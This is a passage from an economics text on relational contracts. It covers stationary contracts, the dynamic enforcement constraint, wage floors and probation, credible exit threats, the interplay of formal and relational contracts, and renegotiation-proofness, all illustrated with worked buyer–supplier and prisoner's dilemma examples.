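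The proof applies this exchange throughout an optimal contract. Whatever happens today, the rest of the contract must produce the largest possible surplus. If it did not, the parties could replace it with one that did and give the buyer the whole increase. That would not weaken the supplier's incentives, and it would make the buyer more willing to pay today's bonus. Possible futures therefore differ only in how they divide the surplus. The parties can settle that difference in cash today and start the next period with the same contract.

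Theorem 2 requires circumstances to stay the same, apart from chance events that are independent across periods. An expert who trains a novice faces a different problem in each period, so a stationary contract would not work. The theorem also requires both parties to see the results on which payments depend. If only the buyer can judge the quality, the buyer may lie about it, and MacLeod and Malcomson note that some costly conflict is then unavoidable.

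Theorem 3 sets a limit on how strong the incentives in a stationary contract can be. The contract can combine a bonus for good results with a fine for bad ones, which the supplier pays to the buyer. The buyer will pay a bonus only if it is no larger than the buyer's discounted future gain. The supplier will pay a fine only if it is no larger than the supplier's discounted future gain. Adding the two limits gives

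highest payment − lowest payment ≤ [δ/(1−δ)] × surplus.

Levin called this the dynamic enforcement constraint. Conversely, if a payment scheme satisfies it and also makes the supplier want to do the work, the parties can choose the base payment so that each gets enough of the surplus to keep its side of the agreement.

In the example with luck, careful work raises the chance of a good component from 0.1 to 0.9. A supplier who takes care therefore gains 0.8 times the difference between the payment for a good component and the payment for a bad one. To cover a cost of 4, the difference must be at least 4/0.8 = 5, so the parties need

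3δ/(1−δ) ≥ 5,

or δ ≥ 5/8. At exactly that discount factor, with the surplus split evenly, each party's future gain is worth 2.5. The buyer can then promise a bonus of 2.5 for a good component, and the supplier a fine of 2.5 for a bad one.

If the component always revealed how the supplier had worked, a difference in pay of 4 would be enough, and Theorem 3 would reduce to MacLeod and Malcomson's condition. Luck makes the contract harder to sustain here because it lowers the surplus from 4 to 3 and raises the difference in pay that the supplier needs from 4 to 5.

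### When a court enforces part of the pay

Adding the conditions works the same way without an exit, as long as the modeller knows the worst equilibrium. An example from Watson shows why a stronger legal contract can weaken a relational one.

A worker can do nothing or put effort into one of three projects, and the manager gets the revenue. The two cannot separate. A court cannot see the worker's choice, but it can see a signal that is either high or low, and it will enforce a bonus when the signal is high.

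| Project | Worker's cost | Revenue | Chance of a high signal | Joint earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 19 | 1/2 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 1/4 | 6 |
| 3 | 22 | 28 | 1 | 6 |

Project 1 gives the two parties the highest combined payoff, but no court-enforced bonus makes the worker choose it. With a bonus of 4, the worker expects −9 from project 1 and could get 0 by doing nothing, so the temptation to cheat is 9. With a bonus of 28, the worker expects 3 from project 1 and 6 from either of the others, so the temptation falls to 3.

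The larger bonus reduces the temptation to deviate but requires more patience. With a bonus of 4, the worker's and the manager's worst equilibrium payoffs are both zero, so their gain from cooperating is their full joint earnings of 8. They can sustain project 1 if 8δ/(1−δ) ≥ 9, or δ ≥ 9/17, about 0.53. With a bonus of 28, the worker can always get 6 by choosing project 2 or 3, so the gain from cooperating is only 2. They then need 2δ/(1−δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 3/5. The required δ is higher because the larger bonus cuts the temptation to a third, from 9 to 3, but cuts the gain from cooperating to a quarter, from 8 to 2.

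### A supplier who dislikes risk

In all these results, a unit of money is worth the same to whoever has it. In their original paper, MacLeod and Malcomson called this a convenient simplification and pointed out that risk aversion plays no role in a model without uncertainty. But even without uncertainty, payments would no longer cancel out if extra income mattered less to a supplier the more it already had. A payment would still cost the buyer its full amount, but its value to the supplier would depend on the supplier's other income.

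Suppose the supplier earns 4 per period, cannot save or borrow, and has a utility equal to the square root of its income. The buyer wants to reward good work with one extra unit of utility, and δ is 0.6. A single bonus would have to raise this period's utility from 2 to 3, which means raising income from 4 to 9 and costs the buyer 5. The buyer could instead raise utility by 0.4 in this and every later period, which has the same discounted value to the supplier. Income would then rise from 4 to 5.76 per period, and the extra 1.76 would cost the buyer a discounted total of 4.4.

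A cash bonus is therefore no longer as good as better terms later, and the argument for stationary contracts fails. The best contract spreads rewards over time, so today's terms depend on past results. The modeller must track the utility the buyer has already promised the supplier and find the buyer's highest payoff for each possible promise. This again requires the recursive method of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti. The exit rule still determines each party's worst payoff, but it no longer reduces the rest of the problem to a single sum.

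### A floor under the supplier's pay

A party may also be unable to pay what the contract requires. MacLeod and Malcomson let the base payment take any value, positive or negative, so a worker can pay an entry fee for a good job. Many workers could not afford the fee, and a minimum wage might rule it out. Economists use the term "limited liability" for such a lower limit on what a party can end up with.

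Fong and Li (2009), in *Relational Contracts, Limited Liability, and Employment Dynamics*, added a wage floor to a version of Levin's model with two levels of effort and two possible results, as in the example with luck. Let δ be 0.75. Without a floor, the buyer can offer a base payment of 0.5 and a bonus of 5 for a good component. The supplier then averages 0.5 + 4.5 − 4 = 1, which equals its outside option, and the buyer gets the remaining 4.

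Now suppose the supplier must get at least 1.5 in every period. With the same bonus, it averages 2 and the buyer gets 3. The buyer can't recover the difference with an entry fee, because the fee would take the supplier below 1.5 in the period it is paid. The parties can no longer divide the surplus freely, so the buyer may prefer a contract that wastes some of it.

In Fong and Li's solution, the relationship begins with a probation period at the lowest permitted wage. The buyer eventually either dismisses the supplier or gives it tenure, after which the relationship is permanent and the supplier earns a bonus for every good result. With the numbers above, the best contract for the buyer works as follows:

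| Stage | Base payment | After a good component | After a bad component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation, first chance | 1.5 | Bonus of 2.75, then tenure | Second chance |
| Probation, second chance | 1.5 | Bonus of 2, then tenure | The contract ends |
| Tenure | 1.5 | Bonus of 5 | No bonus |

Tenure gives the supplier 1 per period more than its outside option, so the prospect of tenure is part of the reward and the buyer can pay smaller bonuses during probation. For example, suppose the supplier is on its second chance and must gain 5 more from delivering a good component than a bad one. A good component brings tenure, which is worth 3 more than dismissal at δ = 0.75, and a bonus of 2 provides the rest.

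Under this contract, the buyer averages 3.546 per period, compared with 3 if it granted tenure at the start. The supplier's average falls from 2 to 1.438. Their joint earnings drop slightly below 5 because, in one case in a hundred, a careful supplier produces two bad components in a row and loses the contract. Dismissing the supplier after a single bad component would earn the buyer slightly less, 3.525, because it would end the relationship ten times as often. A third chance would be too generous, leaving the buyer with 3.42.

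According to Fong and Li, the buyer offers job security first and bonuses later because security creates surplus for the two parties to share by making the relationship likely to last longer, whereas a bonus only moves money from one to the other. Henry Ford's five-dollar day had a similar pattern. Workers earned about 2.50 dollars a day, the market wage, for six months before they qualified for 5 dollars, and some feared that Ford would dismiss them just before the six months were up.

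The buyer can credibly promise only a limited bonus. If the floor were 2 instead of 1.5, the buyer would gain only 1.5 per period from a supplier with tenure. At δ = 0.75, those future gains are worth 4.5, so the buyer would not pay a bonus of 5. It would have to keep using the threat of dismissal, and no supplier would ever be completely safe. In Fong and Li's terms, such a relationship has too little surplus for tenure, even though the same surplus would be ample without the floor.

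The floor also changes how the contract is solved. Without a floor, the graph of the buyer's highest payoff against the supplier's payoff is a straight line, along which one party gains exactly what the other loses. The floor limits this one-for-one exchange to the region that corresponds to tenure. During probation, each point on the curve depends on the points that would follow a good and a bad component, so Fong and Li had to solve for the whole curve at once, using the method of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti.

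The exit rule still fixes the lowest payoff that the supplier can get, but we again have to find the best way to deliver that payoff. This matters to the buyer because bad components now lead to punishment even when the supplier has been careful. Fong and Li found that if the floor is low enough but still matters, a better punishment than separation is to keep the supplier on the lowest wage for a period, during which it does no useful work, and then return to working normally. This can hold the supplier to its outside option while leaving the buyer better off than a permanent separation would.

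The published version, *Relational contracts, limited liability, and employment dynamics* (2017), compares these relationships with ones in which the firm can commit to a long-term contract. Without that commitment, the relationship is less likely to survive, produces less when it does, and can keep cycling between phases, whereas with commitment it always settles into a steady state.

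## Checking whether the threat to leave is credible and costly

The exit rule gives the correct worst payoffs only if the parties would really part after a breach, and it deters cheating only if parting would leave them worse off.

### When poor work is better than none

In the buyer and supplier example, poor work is worth nothing, so parties who no longer trust each other have no reason to trade. Suppose instead that the buyer can use a poor component in a cheaper product, where it is worth 3. If the buyer pays 1.5 in advance and the supplier delivers a poor component at no cost, each gets 1.5 per period without having to trust the other. Leaving would bring each only 1, so neither wants to leave after a breach.

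MacLeod finds the same weakness in the theory that customers punish a bad seller by never coming back. A seller that expects them to stay away can cut its price until even a poor product is worth buying. The threat is therefore credible only if no price lets both sides gain from trading a poor product.

If one party walks out, the other still can do no better than walk out too. But now each would leave only because it expected the other to leave. The extra requirement in MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) rules out such a plan, because staying is as good as leaving if the other party leaves, and better if the other party stays.

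The simplest correction is to use the payoffs from poor work instead of the outside options. Good work earns the parties 6 together, so a breach followed by poor work forever costs them 3 per period, where a separation would have cost them 4. The pooled condition becomes

3δ/(1−δ) ≥ 4,

or δ ≥ 4/7, up from 1/2. More generally, if the parties would earn F together after a breach, where F is at least 2, the threshold is 4/(10 − F).

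Levin's 2003 model avoids the problem by assuming that the parties earn less by trading without effort than they would apart. They would therefore refuse to trade if there were only one period, so a plan to refuse in every period is credible. Schmidt and Schnitzer's *The interaction of explicit and implicit contracts* (1995) similarly assumes that a firm would lose money by rehiring a worker after a breach, because the worker would do as little as possible. The assumption is reasonable for a night guard who sleeps through the shift, but less so for a supplier whose careless work still sells at a discount.

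### New terms instead of a separation

When poor work has some value, MacLeod's remedy is to keep trading on different terms. If the buyer withholds a bonus, the total payment rises to 9 from the next period on, all of it in the base payment, which leaves the buyer with 1. If the supplier does poor work, the total payment falls to 5, which leaves the supplier with 1. In both cases the supplier goes on doing good work. The party that cheated gets what it would have got by leaving, so the threshold returns to 1/2 even though poor work is worth 3. Fahn and colleagues, who credit the idea to Levin, point out that the parties therefore need not separate after a breach.

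The new terms must also be self-enforcing. Let δ be 0.55. With a total payment of 9, the supplier gains 4 per period over its outside option. Those future gains are worth 4.89 today, which is more than the 4 it would save by doing poor work. With a total payment of 5, the buyer's future gains are also worth 4.89, so it will pay a bonus of up to that amount, which is enough to cover the supplier's cost.

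The injured party must also be willing to hold out for its new terms. A buyer that has withheld a bonus would rather not pay 9, and might instead offer the supplier 1.5 in advance for a poor component. The supplier gets 1.5 this period if it accepts and 1 if it refuses, so it would accept if the buyer would start paying 9 in the next period either way. The plan must therefore make accepting less profitable than refusing, for instance by having the parties trade poor components at 1.5 from then on if the supplier accepts. The supplier would then average 1.5 by accepting and 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 5 = 3.2 by refusing, so it refuses.

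MacLeod gives disbelief as another reason to refuse an attractive offer. If the buyer offers better terms after breaking a promise, the supplier may conclude that the buyer will break the new promise too. A buyer may likewise turn down a seller's unusually low price as too good to be true. In these cases the party that refuses was getting no more than its outside option, so it loses nothing by leaving. Disbelief gives a supplier a reason to refuse promises, but not to refuse cash in advance for work that costs it nothing.

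### Exit by one party or by both

In all these models, either party can end the relationship without the other's consent. The injured party can therefore carry out its threat to leave, and a party being punished can escape by leaving.

Suppose instead that both parties must agree to separate, like two firms that own a factory together and can sell it only jointly. A punished party can then no longer escape by leaving alone. In the prisoner's dilemma with the harmful action H, where each player gets 2 per period after a separation, the players could cooperate only if δ was at least 1/2. When both must agree to separate, the threat of one period of H followed by cooperation can again deter cheating, and the threshold falls back to 1/4.

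This harsher punishment is fragile, though, because it works only as long as the players fail to agree on parting. At δ = 0.3 it is worth 0.2 per period to each player, while parting is worth 2, so both would sign if they expected the other to sign.

The threat to leave is weaker when both parties must consent to separation. A buyer that has withheld a bonus and still gets 1.5 per period from poor components will not agree to a separation that gives it only 1. The supplier is then stuck with a partner it no longer trusts, so the modeller should use the payoffs from poor work as the fallback.

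### When a court offers a second chance

Suppose an independent inspector, who charges 1 per period, could certify the quality of each component so that a court could enforce good work. After a breach, the buyer and supplier could hire the inspector and earn 6 − 1 = 5 together without having to trust each other. The threshold becomes 4/(10 − 5) = 0.8.

At δ = 0.6, trust would be enough without an inspector. Because one is available, the parties must hire the inspector in every period and give up 1 of the 6 they could earn. If the inspector worked for nothing, the fallback would be worth 6 and nobody would lose anything by cheating, so the relational contract would fail at any discount factor. That failure would do no harm, since the court would provide the same result for free.

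Schmidt and Schnitzer analyse a formal contract that costs C to write and then lasts forever. If it would secure the same good work as the relational contract, cheating costs the parties only the price of writing it in the next period. The relational contract then survives if

δC ≥ 4.

At δ = 0.6, the relational contract survives only if the cost of a formal contract, C, is at least 6.67. If C is lower, the relational contract fails and the parties have to pay for a formal one. Once C exceeds 10, the present value of the whole surplus, the formal contract is not worth writing and the fallback is separation again.

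Usually a court can enforce only part of the work. Suppose that punctual delivery accounts for 1 of the supplier's cost of 4 and that a court can enforce it, but that quality still depends on trust. The supplier can then save only 3 by cheating. The effect on the relational contract depends on what a punctual but poor component is worth to the buyer:

| What a court can enforce | Saving from cheating | Joint earnings after a breach | Lowest δ |
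|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Punctuality, with poor components worth nothing | 3 | 2 | 3/7 |
| Punctuality, with punctual poor components worth 5 | 3 | 4 | 3/5 |

In the second row, the court reduces the temptation and leaves the punishment unchanged. In the third row, the parties could earn 5 − 1 = 4 together without trust, so the punishment is also milder, which outweighs the smaller temptation. They still do better to put punctuality in the formal contract from the start, because if they left it to trust as well, the supplier could save the full 4 by cheating, and they would need a δ of 2/3.

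### Pay by results and pay by judgement

*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) studies this problem inside a firm. The employer and worker can both judge the worker's contribution, but a court can see only a cruder measure, and paying by that measure alone can do damage. In 1992 the retailer Sears abolished a commission scheme in its car repair shops because mechanics had misled customers into paying for unnecessary repairs.

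The 1993 working paper by Baker and colleagues sets out the model in full. Harder work makes success more likely, and success is worth 1 to the firm. The firm promises one bonus for success, which the worker must trust it to pay, and another, enforced by courts, when the cruder measure is high. Effort affects this measure strongly on some days and hardly at all on others, and only the worker knows which kind of day it is. The variance of this effect shows how distorted the measure is, and would be zero for a perfect measure.

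If the firm breaks its promise, the worker will never again accept a contract that relies on trust, but will still work for a court-enforced bonus if the pay is good enough. For an illustration with a discount rate of 8 per cent, the formulas of Baker and colleagues give the following bonuses:

| Variance of the measure's response to effort | Bonus based on trust | Court-enforced bonus |
|---|---|---|
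| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 3.17 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| No measure available | 0.69 | 0 |

A bonus of 1 for success would make the worker choose the efficient effort. When the variance is below about 0.92, the measure is good enough that the firm would break any promise of a discretionary bonus and rely on the formal contract. As the measure gets worse, the firm loses more by breaking a promise, so it can credibly promise a larger bonus.

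The pattern reverses at a variance of about 3.17, because beyond that point the firm would lose money if it relied on the measure alone. A firm that broke its promise would then have to shut down, with or without the measure. When used alongside the discretionary bonus, the measure still makes an honest relationship more profitable, so the firm has more to lose. At a variance of 10, the measure raises the bonus that the firm can credibly promise from 0.69 to 0.71.

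The harm that formal contracts do in these models depends on how people behave after a breach. Schmidt and Schnitzer assume, without modeling the bargaining, that the parties then sign the best formal contract available and divide its surplus in fixed proportions. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that going back to a formal contract forever is not the harshest credible punishment, but expect their qualitative results to hold under harsher ones.

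In the inspector example, a harsher punishment allows the relational contract to survive at values of δ below 0.8. Suppose δ = 0.6, the buyer has withheld a bonus, and the supplier now insists on a total payment of 9. The buyer instead proposes hiring the inspector for one period, which could give the supplier at most 4 if the buyer is to keep its 1. If the plan treats accepting as a breach by the supplier and gives it 1 per period from the next period on, accepting is worth an average of 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. Refusing is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4, so the supplier refuses and the buyer cannot use the inspector to escape its punishment. This requires the parties to coordinate on a demanding plan just after one of them has cheated. If they have lost all trust in each other, the formal contract is the more natural fallback.

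MacLeod cites theoretical work by Bernheim and Whinston (1998) in which parties deliberately leave terms legally unenforceable to make a better relational contract possible. MacLeod also reports that the legal scholar Robert Scott found examples in court cases.

### A formal contract for the final stage

A formal contract can also help when both parties know when their relationship will end. Business alliances often begin with loose arrangements and become formal later. In *Hybrid Contracting in Repeated Interactions*, Ganglmair, Klix and Shin (2025) explain this pattern with a model of two partners who meet a fixed number of times and can each work, loaf or shirk.

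Suppose each partner gets 1 per period if both work, 0.6 if both loaf and 0 if both shirk. A partner who shirks while the other works gets 1.3. The model includes a moral cost of doing less than one's partner, so in a single period it is an equilibrium for both to loaf and also for both to shirk.

Without a formal contract, the partners can plan to work in every period before the last. In the last period, they loaf if nobody has cheated and shirk if somebody has. A partner who cheats in the second-to-last period gains 0.3 immediately but loses 0.6 in the last, so the plan is self-enforcing if δ is at least 0.5. The partners never work in the last period because nothing can deter them from shirking.

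A contract that forces both partners to work in the last period only makes them stop working one period earlier than before. A partner who cheats in the period before the last loses nothing, because the other must work in the last period regardless. Like the free inspector, the contract fails because it guarantees a good outcome to someone who has cheated.

Ganglmair and colleagues propose more flexible contracts, which take effect only at the end and keep some way of punishing a cheat:

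| Contract for the last period | Loss from cheating just before it | Lowest δ for work in every period |
|---|---|---|
| Both must work | 0 | None |
| Nobody may shirk | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Both must work if nobody has cheated, and shirk otherwise | 1 | 0.3 |

Under the ban on shirking, it becomes an equilibrium for both partners to work in the last period, because loafing while the other works gives a partner a payoff below 1. The partners can therefore work as a reward and loaf as a punishment. The contract in the last row is more powerful, but it requires a court that can verify how both partners behaved throughout the relationship.

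A contract covering every period would secure cooperation at any discount factor, but in this model the partners would have to pay for enforcement at the start. With a contract for only the last period, they pay at the end, which lowers the present value of the cost.

### Starting again with somebody else

Even a credible threat to end the relationship won't deter someone who can find an equally good partner right away. MacLeod and Malcomson recall that their work on exit began with a lecture on worker-run firms. MacLeod wondered how such firms survived when members could leave, and found that successful cooperatives typically made members lose something by leaving.

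Unemployment can make dismissal costly for workers. In the efficiency wage model of Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), a firm dismisses workers it catches shirking, and those workers may not find another job quickly. Fahn and colleagues add that the firm has no reason to lie about what it saw, because it replaces the dismissed worker with an equally good one and so gains nothing.

The same reasoning applies to a supplier that a buyer can replace immediately. The buyer loses nothing by parting, so nobody would believe its promise of a bonus, and it has to offer a fixed payment P. Let f be the chance per period that a dismissed supplier finds another buyer on the same terms. The supplier does good work if

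δ(P − 5)/[1 − δ(1−f)] ≥ 4.

A dismissed supplier loses P − 5 each period until it finds a new buyer. At δ = 0.6, the earlier minimum of 7.67 is enough only if the supplier never finds one. If it has a one-in-five chance of finding one each period, the buyer must pay 8.47. At a one-in-three chance, the payment reaches 9, the most the buyer is willing to pay. If suppliers can find new buyers any faster, trade in good components breaks down.

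Carmichael objected in 1985 that this does not explain why anyone is unemployed against their will. Only future pay motivates a worker, so a firm could offer a low starting wage followed by a high one. Workers would compete for the job until it was no better overall than unemployment. MacLeod and Malcomson answered in 1989 that if a firm offers less than the customary wage, workers may conclude that it will not treat them fairly later and so shirk from the start, which makes the low offer unprofitable. Carmichael's conclusion therefore does not follow in every equilibrium, though their answer takes the custom as given.

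The scarcer side of the market finds new partners faster. In later work, MacLeod and Malcomson considered markets where as many workers and jobs as possible are matched. If there are more workers than jobs, a firm can replace a worker at once, so only the worker can have something to lose if the match ends, and firms must pay efficiency wages. If there are more jobs than workers, a worker can move at once, so the firm must have something to lose, which lets it credibly promise bonuses. They link the first case to industries where creating a job requires expensive equipment, and the second to service jobs.

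What outsiders know also affects how easily a party can start again. MacLeod notes that if a job pays a high fixed wage, other employers will take a separation as a sign that the worker did badly. If the firm had promised a bonus instead, they should suspect the firm of not paying it. According to the economic historian Avner Greif, the Maghribi traders of the Middle Ages kept track of each other's dealings, so a member who cheated one trader lost the trust of the rest. The Genoese faced the same risk of agents running off with the goods, but relied on efficiency wages.

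### Gifts and slow starts

If outsiders know nothing about a newcomer's past, the parties can make the start of every relationship costly. Suppose players of the original prisoner's dilemma can find a new partner every period. A player could promise to cooperate, defect and move on, getting 4 each time, while honest players get 3. Now let every relationship begin with an expense of g. Defecting still gains the player 1, but the player must pay g again in the next period. Honesty is at least as good if

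δg ≥ 1.

At δ = 0.8, g must be at least 1.25. Starting a relationship is still worthwhile, because cooperation brings 2 more per period than mutual defection, which adds up to 10.

At least part of the money has to be wasted, so a cash fee paid to the partner would not work as well. If two newcomers paid each other 1.25, the payments would cancel out and starting again would cost nothing. If only one side paid, the other would be tempted to find fault with each new partner, leave, and collect a fee from the next.

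Gifts can serve this purpose. *Gift Giving and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Carmichael and Macleod, 1997) uses an evolutionary model to show that a custom of giving gifts at the start of a relationship can lead to trust and cooperation. The model predicts that goods used as gifts may have little practical value. If two players exchange gifts that cost 2.50 apiece, and each values the gift received at half its price, each player loses 1.25, as the example requires. If they valued the gifts at full price, the exchange would deter nobody. The money that firms spend on advertising or lavish shops can play a similar role, because they cannot recover it if they lose their customers.

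A slow start also means that players lose by changing partners. Suppose that new partners in the prisoner's dilemma both defect in their first period together and cooperate afterwards. A player who cheats gains 1 but then has to start again with a new partner, getting 1 in the next period instead of 3. This later loss of 2 is enough to deter cheating if δ is at least 1/2.

Any new pair, however, would rather skip the first period. They could cooperate at once and still be deterred from cheating, because each would face a slow start with a new partner after leaving. If every pair did this, nobody would face a slow start and the deterrent would disappear.

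Some newcomers may be so impatient that they would cheat at the first opportunity. Because this is private information, it is sensible to begin with little at stake and raise the stakes once a partner has proved reliable. Ghosh and Ray (2023) review models of this kind. As MacLeod and Malcomson summarise them, performance is low at first because there is little trust, and then rises with the value of the relationship. A party that leaves loses this trust and has to start again with someone who does not yet know whether it will cheat.

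## Choosing among the contracts that remain: division and renegotiation

The exit rule determines how much good work the buyer and supplier can sustain, but not how they divide the surplus. At δ = 0.6, any total payment from 5 to 9 is self-enforcing.

The buyer and supplier could settle this by bargaining at the outset. Under the standard bargaining rule, which Watson applies to one-off contracts, each party gets what it would have had without an agreement, plus a fixed share of the gain from agreeing that measures its bargaining power. Without an agreement each would get 1 per period, and trading gives them a joint gain of 4. If they are equally powerful, each gets 1 + 2 = 3 and the total payment is 7. A supplier with three quarters of the bargaining power would get 1 + 3 = 4, so the total payment would be 8.

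But parties who can bargain at the outset can presumably bargain again later, including after a breach. This affects the division and also casts doubt on whether they would carry out the threat to separate.

### The case for forgiving a breach

Suppose the base payment is 5, the bonus is 2 and the buyer withholds the bonus. Under the plan, both parties should then leave, but each would lose future gains worth 3 today. Leaving would not bring the bonus back. MacLeod and Malcomson compare the breach to a sunk cost, which rational people ignore when deciding what to do next. Both parties would be better off agreeing to carry on as before.

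Forgiving a breach is sensible once it has happened, but a buyer that expects to be forgiven has no reason to pay the bonus, so the agreement fails.

Subgame perfection does not rule out this problem, because it only requires that neither party can gain by departing from the plan on its own. The objection is that the parties can talk and change their plans together. Economists call an equilibrium renegotiation-proof if the parties would never jointly want to replace it, though they disagree about which replacements to consider.

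### Moving the surplus instead of destroying it

MacLeod and Malcomson recall that when they wrote their original paper, they missed a solution that Van Damme published for the prisoner's dilemma in the same year, 1989. In that solution, the players respond to a defection by switching to the efficient equilibrium that is best for the victim.

In the original prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, a single period of penance is enough. The offender cooperates while the victim defects, and then both cooperate again. The victim gets 4 during the penance and has no reason to cut it short. The offender gets 0 and then 3 in every later period, an average of 3δ. Refusing would bring 1 immediately and restart the penance, so the offender submits if δ is at least 1/3. The penance deters the original defection if

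3 ≥ 4(1−δ) + δ × 3δ,

which also holds when δ is at least 1/3. The players therefore need no more patience than they did with the grim trigger strategy.

Levin extended the argument to relational contracts in Corollary 1 of the 2003 paper. The parties can write an optimal contract so that at the start of every period, whatever has happened before, the rest of the contract still produces the largest possible surplus. A breach changes only who gets it. For the buyer and supplier, the total payment moves to 9 or 5 after a breach, as in MacLeod's remedy for cases where poor work has some value. At δ = 0.6, the whole contract could look like this:

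| Who cheated last | Base payment | Bonus | Supplier's payoff per period | Buyer's payoff per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| The buyer | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| The supplier | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

A buyer that withholds the bonus of 2 moves to the second row and loses 2 in every later period, a total loss worth 3 today. A supplier that does poor work saves 4 but loses the bonus of 2 and future gains worth 3. In the last row, any bonus from 4 to 6 would work if the base payment is adjusted to keep the total at 5.

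Good work continues in all three rows, and the two parties always earn 6 together. Any change in the terms that helped one party would hurt the other, so they would never both agree to renegotiate.

Goldlücke and Kranz (2013), in *Renegotiation-Proof Relational Contracts*, cite cartels that used similar penalties, requiring a firm that broke the agreement to buy a certain quantity from a competitor or hand over a valuable customer. A price war would hurt all the members, so they would be tempted to overlook the violation instead. Compensation gives the injured firms a reason to insist on the penalty.

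The solution depends on money being worth the same to both parties, so that a payment transfers surplus from one to the other without changing the total. MacLeod and Malcomson note that a renegotiation-proof equilibrium may not exist if one party dislikes risk.

### When the offender refuses to pay

No court enforces the fine either, so a buyer who has cheated needs some other reason to pay the 9 in advance. In the supply game, if the buyer refuses, the supplier does no work for the buyer in that period and demands the 9 again in the next. This wastes a period's surplus, so the parties might want to renegotiate at that point.

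Goldlücke and Kranz point out that Levin's argument allows for talks only at the start of a period, before anyone has paid. They also consider talks after the payments are due but before the parties act.

The supply game survives this stricter test. Suppose the buyer has not paid and proposes that the supplier do good work now in return for money later. Once the buyer has a component worth 10, it can refuse to pay and still get at least 1 in every later period, so its average payoff is at least 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6. The two can earn at most 6 together, which leaves at most 1.4 for the supplier. The supplier turns the proposal down because it would average 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4 by waiting a period and then collecting 9 each time.

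Goldlücke and Kranz prove the general result for relationships in which only one side has to work. Punishing the worker requires no waste, because the worker can keep working for less money. Punishing the payer requires a threat to stop work, but the worker would rather carry out that threat than deliver first and hope to be paid.

When both sides must make an effort, the test can fail. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma a player who cooperates alone gets −2 instead of 0, so that van Damme's penance is no longer useful. The players can pay each other, and a defector owes the other player a fine. If the defector refuses to pay, both defect for one period and the fine is due again. The largest fine leaves the offender with an average of 1 per period and gives the victim the remaining 5.

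After a refusal, the victim can expect 1 in the current period and 5 afterwards, an average of 1 + 4δ. If both players skipped the punishment and cooperated at once, the victim would get 3. At δ = 0.4 the punishment brings the victim only 2.6, so both players prefer to skip it, but at δ = 0.6 it brings 3.4 and the victim insists on it. The players can therefore cooperate only if δ is at least 1/2, whereas 1/3 would be enough if they could not renegotiate at this stage.

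### Rival definitions

Whether an agreement is renegotiation-proof depends on which alternatives the parties are allowed to consider. In the example just given, they could also agree to forgive part of the debt. At δ = 0.6, if both cooperate immediately after the refusal and the offender pays a smaller fine later, the offender could average 2.2 instead of 1, and the victim 3.8 instead of 3.4. Both would gain, so one could argue that the punishment still isn't credible.

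However, the offender would cooperate under this new deal only for fear of the punishment it replaces. If the players always made such a deal, nobody would fear the punishment, and the offender would have no reason to keep to the deal. Definitions of renegotiation-proofness differ on whether such a deal counts as an alternative to the punishment.

Strong perfection, which Goldlücke and Kranz adapt from Ariel Rubinstein, compares the rest of the plan with every other equilibrium, including those that would not survive renegotiation. Farrell and Maskin proposed two weaker tests in 1989. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if no part of the plan is better for both players than another part. It is strongly renegotiation-proof if, in addition, there is no point at which both players would do better by switching to another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium.

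The table shows the lowest δ at which good work or mutual cooperation passes each test when the parties can pay each other.

| Test | Supply game | Prisoner's dilemma with −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subgame perfection | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Levin's test, with talks only before payments | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Weak renegotiation-proofness | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Strong renegotiation-proofness | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Strong perfection | 1/2 | None |

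The choice of test therefore does not affect how much good work a buyer and a supplier can sustain, but it matters a great deal in games where both sides act.

Goldlücke and Kranz also return to Abreu's two firms, which earn 10 each if both keep output low and 7 each if both choose medium. With fines, the firms can keep output low whenever δ is at least 1/3, but no such agreement satisfies strong perfection. If a firm refuses to pay its fine, the other is supposed to flood the market for a period, after which the offender owes a smaller fine. At δ = 0.5, this gives the offender an average of 0 and the punisher 10.5. Instead, they could both choose medium output for that period and settle the fine later, which could give the offender 3.5 and the punisher 13.5.

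The weaker tests can have odd implications when the players are impatient. In one of Goldlücke and Kranz's examples, two players get 1 each from cooperating and δ is 0.3. They can pass weak renegotiation-proofness by cooperating and each burning 5/12 of a unit of money in every period. The waste makes ordinary cooperation less attractive, so a player carrying out a punishment is less tempted to call it off. Real partners seem unlikely to do this to make their threats credible. The problem does not arise when δ is at least 1/2.

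None of these tests determines how the buyer and supplier divide the surplus. Every total payment from 5 to 9 passes Levin's test, because each produces the whole surplus. In their original paper, MacLeod and Malcomson used a criterion from the game theorist David Pearce that allows only an efficiency wage that gives the buyer no gain or a bonus contract that gives the supplier none. In the example, these are total payments of 9 and 5.

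Pearce took a different view of when people renegotiate, arguing in later work with Abreu and Stacchetti that parties may reopen an agreement even when they can't find an alternative that is better for both at that moment. Under this approach, a punishment is credible if it is no harsher than it needs to be, as Miller and Watson (2023) explain in *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*.

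Modellers could use many other principles to pick out renegotiation-proof equilibria. Bergin and MacLeod compared many of the early definitions in 1993 and concluded that this variety may be part of the reason the concept has not proved useful for explaining observed behaviour. A modeller who reports that a contract is renegotiation-proof should therefore name the test used and state when the parties can talk.

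### Bargaining again in every period

Miller and Watson object to Levin's test for another reason. They think it assumes its conclusion by requiring the parties to have the largest possible surplus after every history. The parties never bargain in the model, because the analyst has already chosen the equilibrium for them.

In Levin's model, one party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Miller and Watson prove that giving this right to the other party, or removing the bargaining stage altogether, leaves the set of equilibrium payoffs unchanged. Suppose the plan is a total payment of 9 and the buyer proposes 5. The supplier can refuse, and the plan can specify that both then carry on at 9. In that case, the right to make offers is worth nothing to the buyer.

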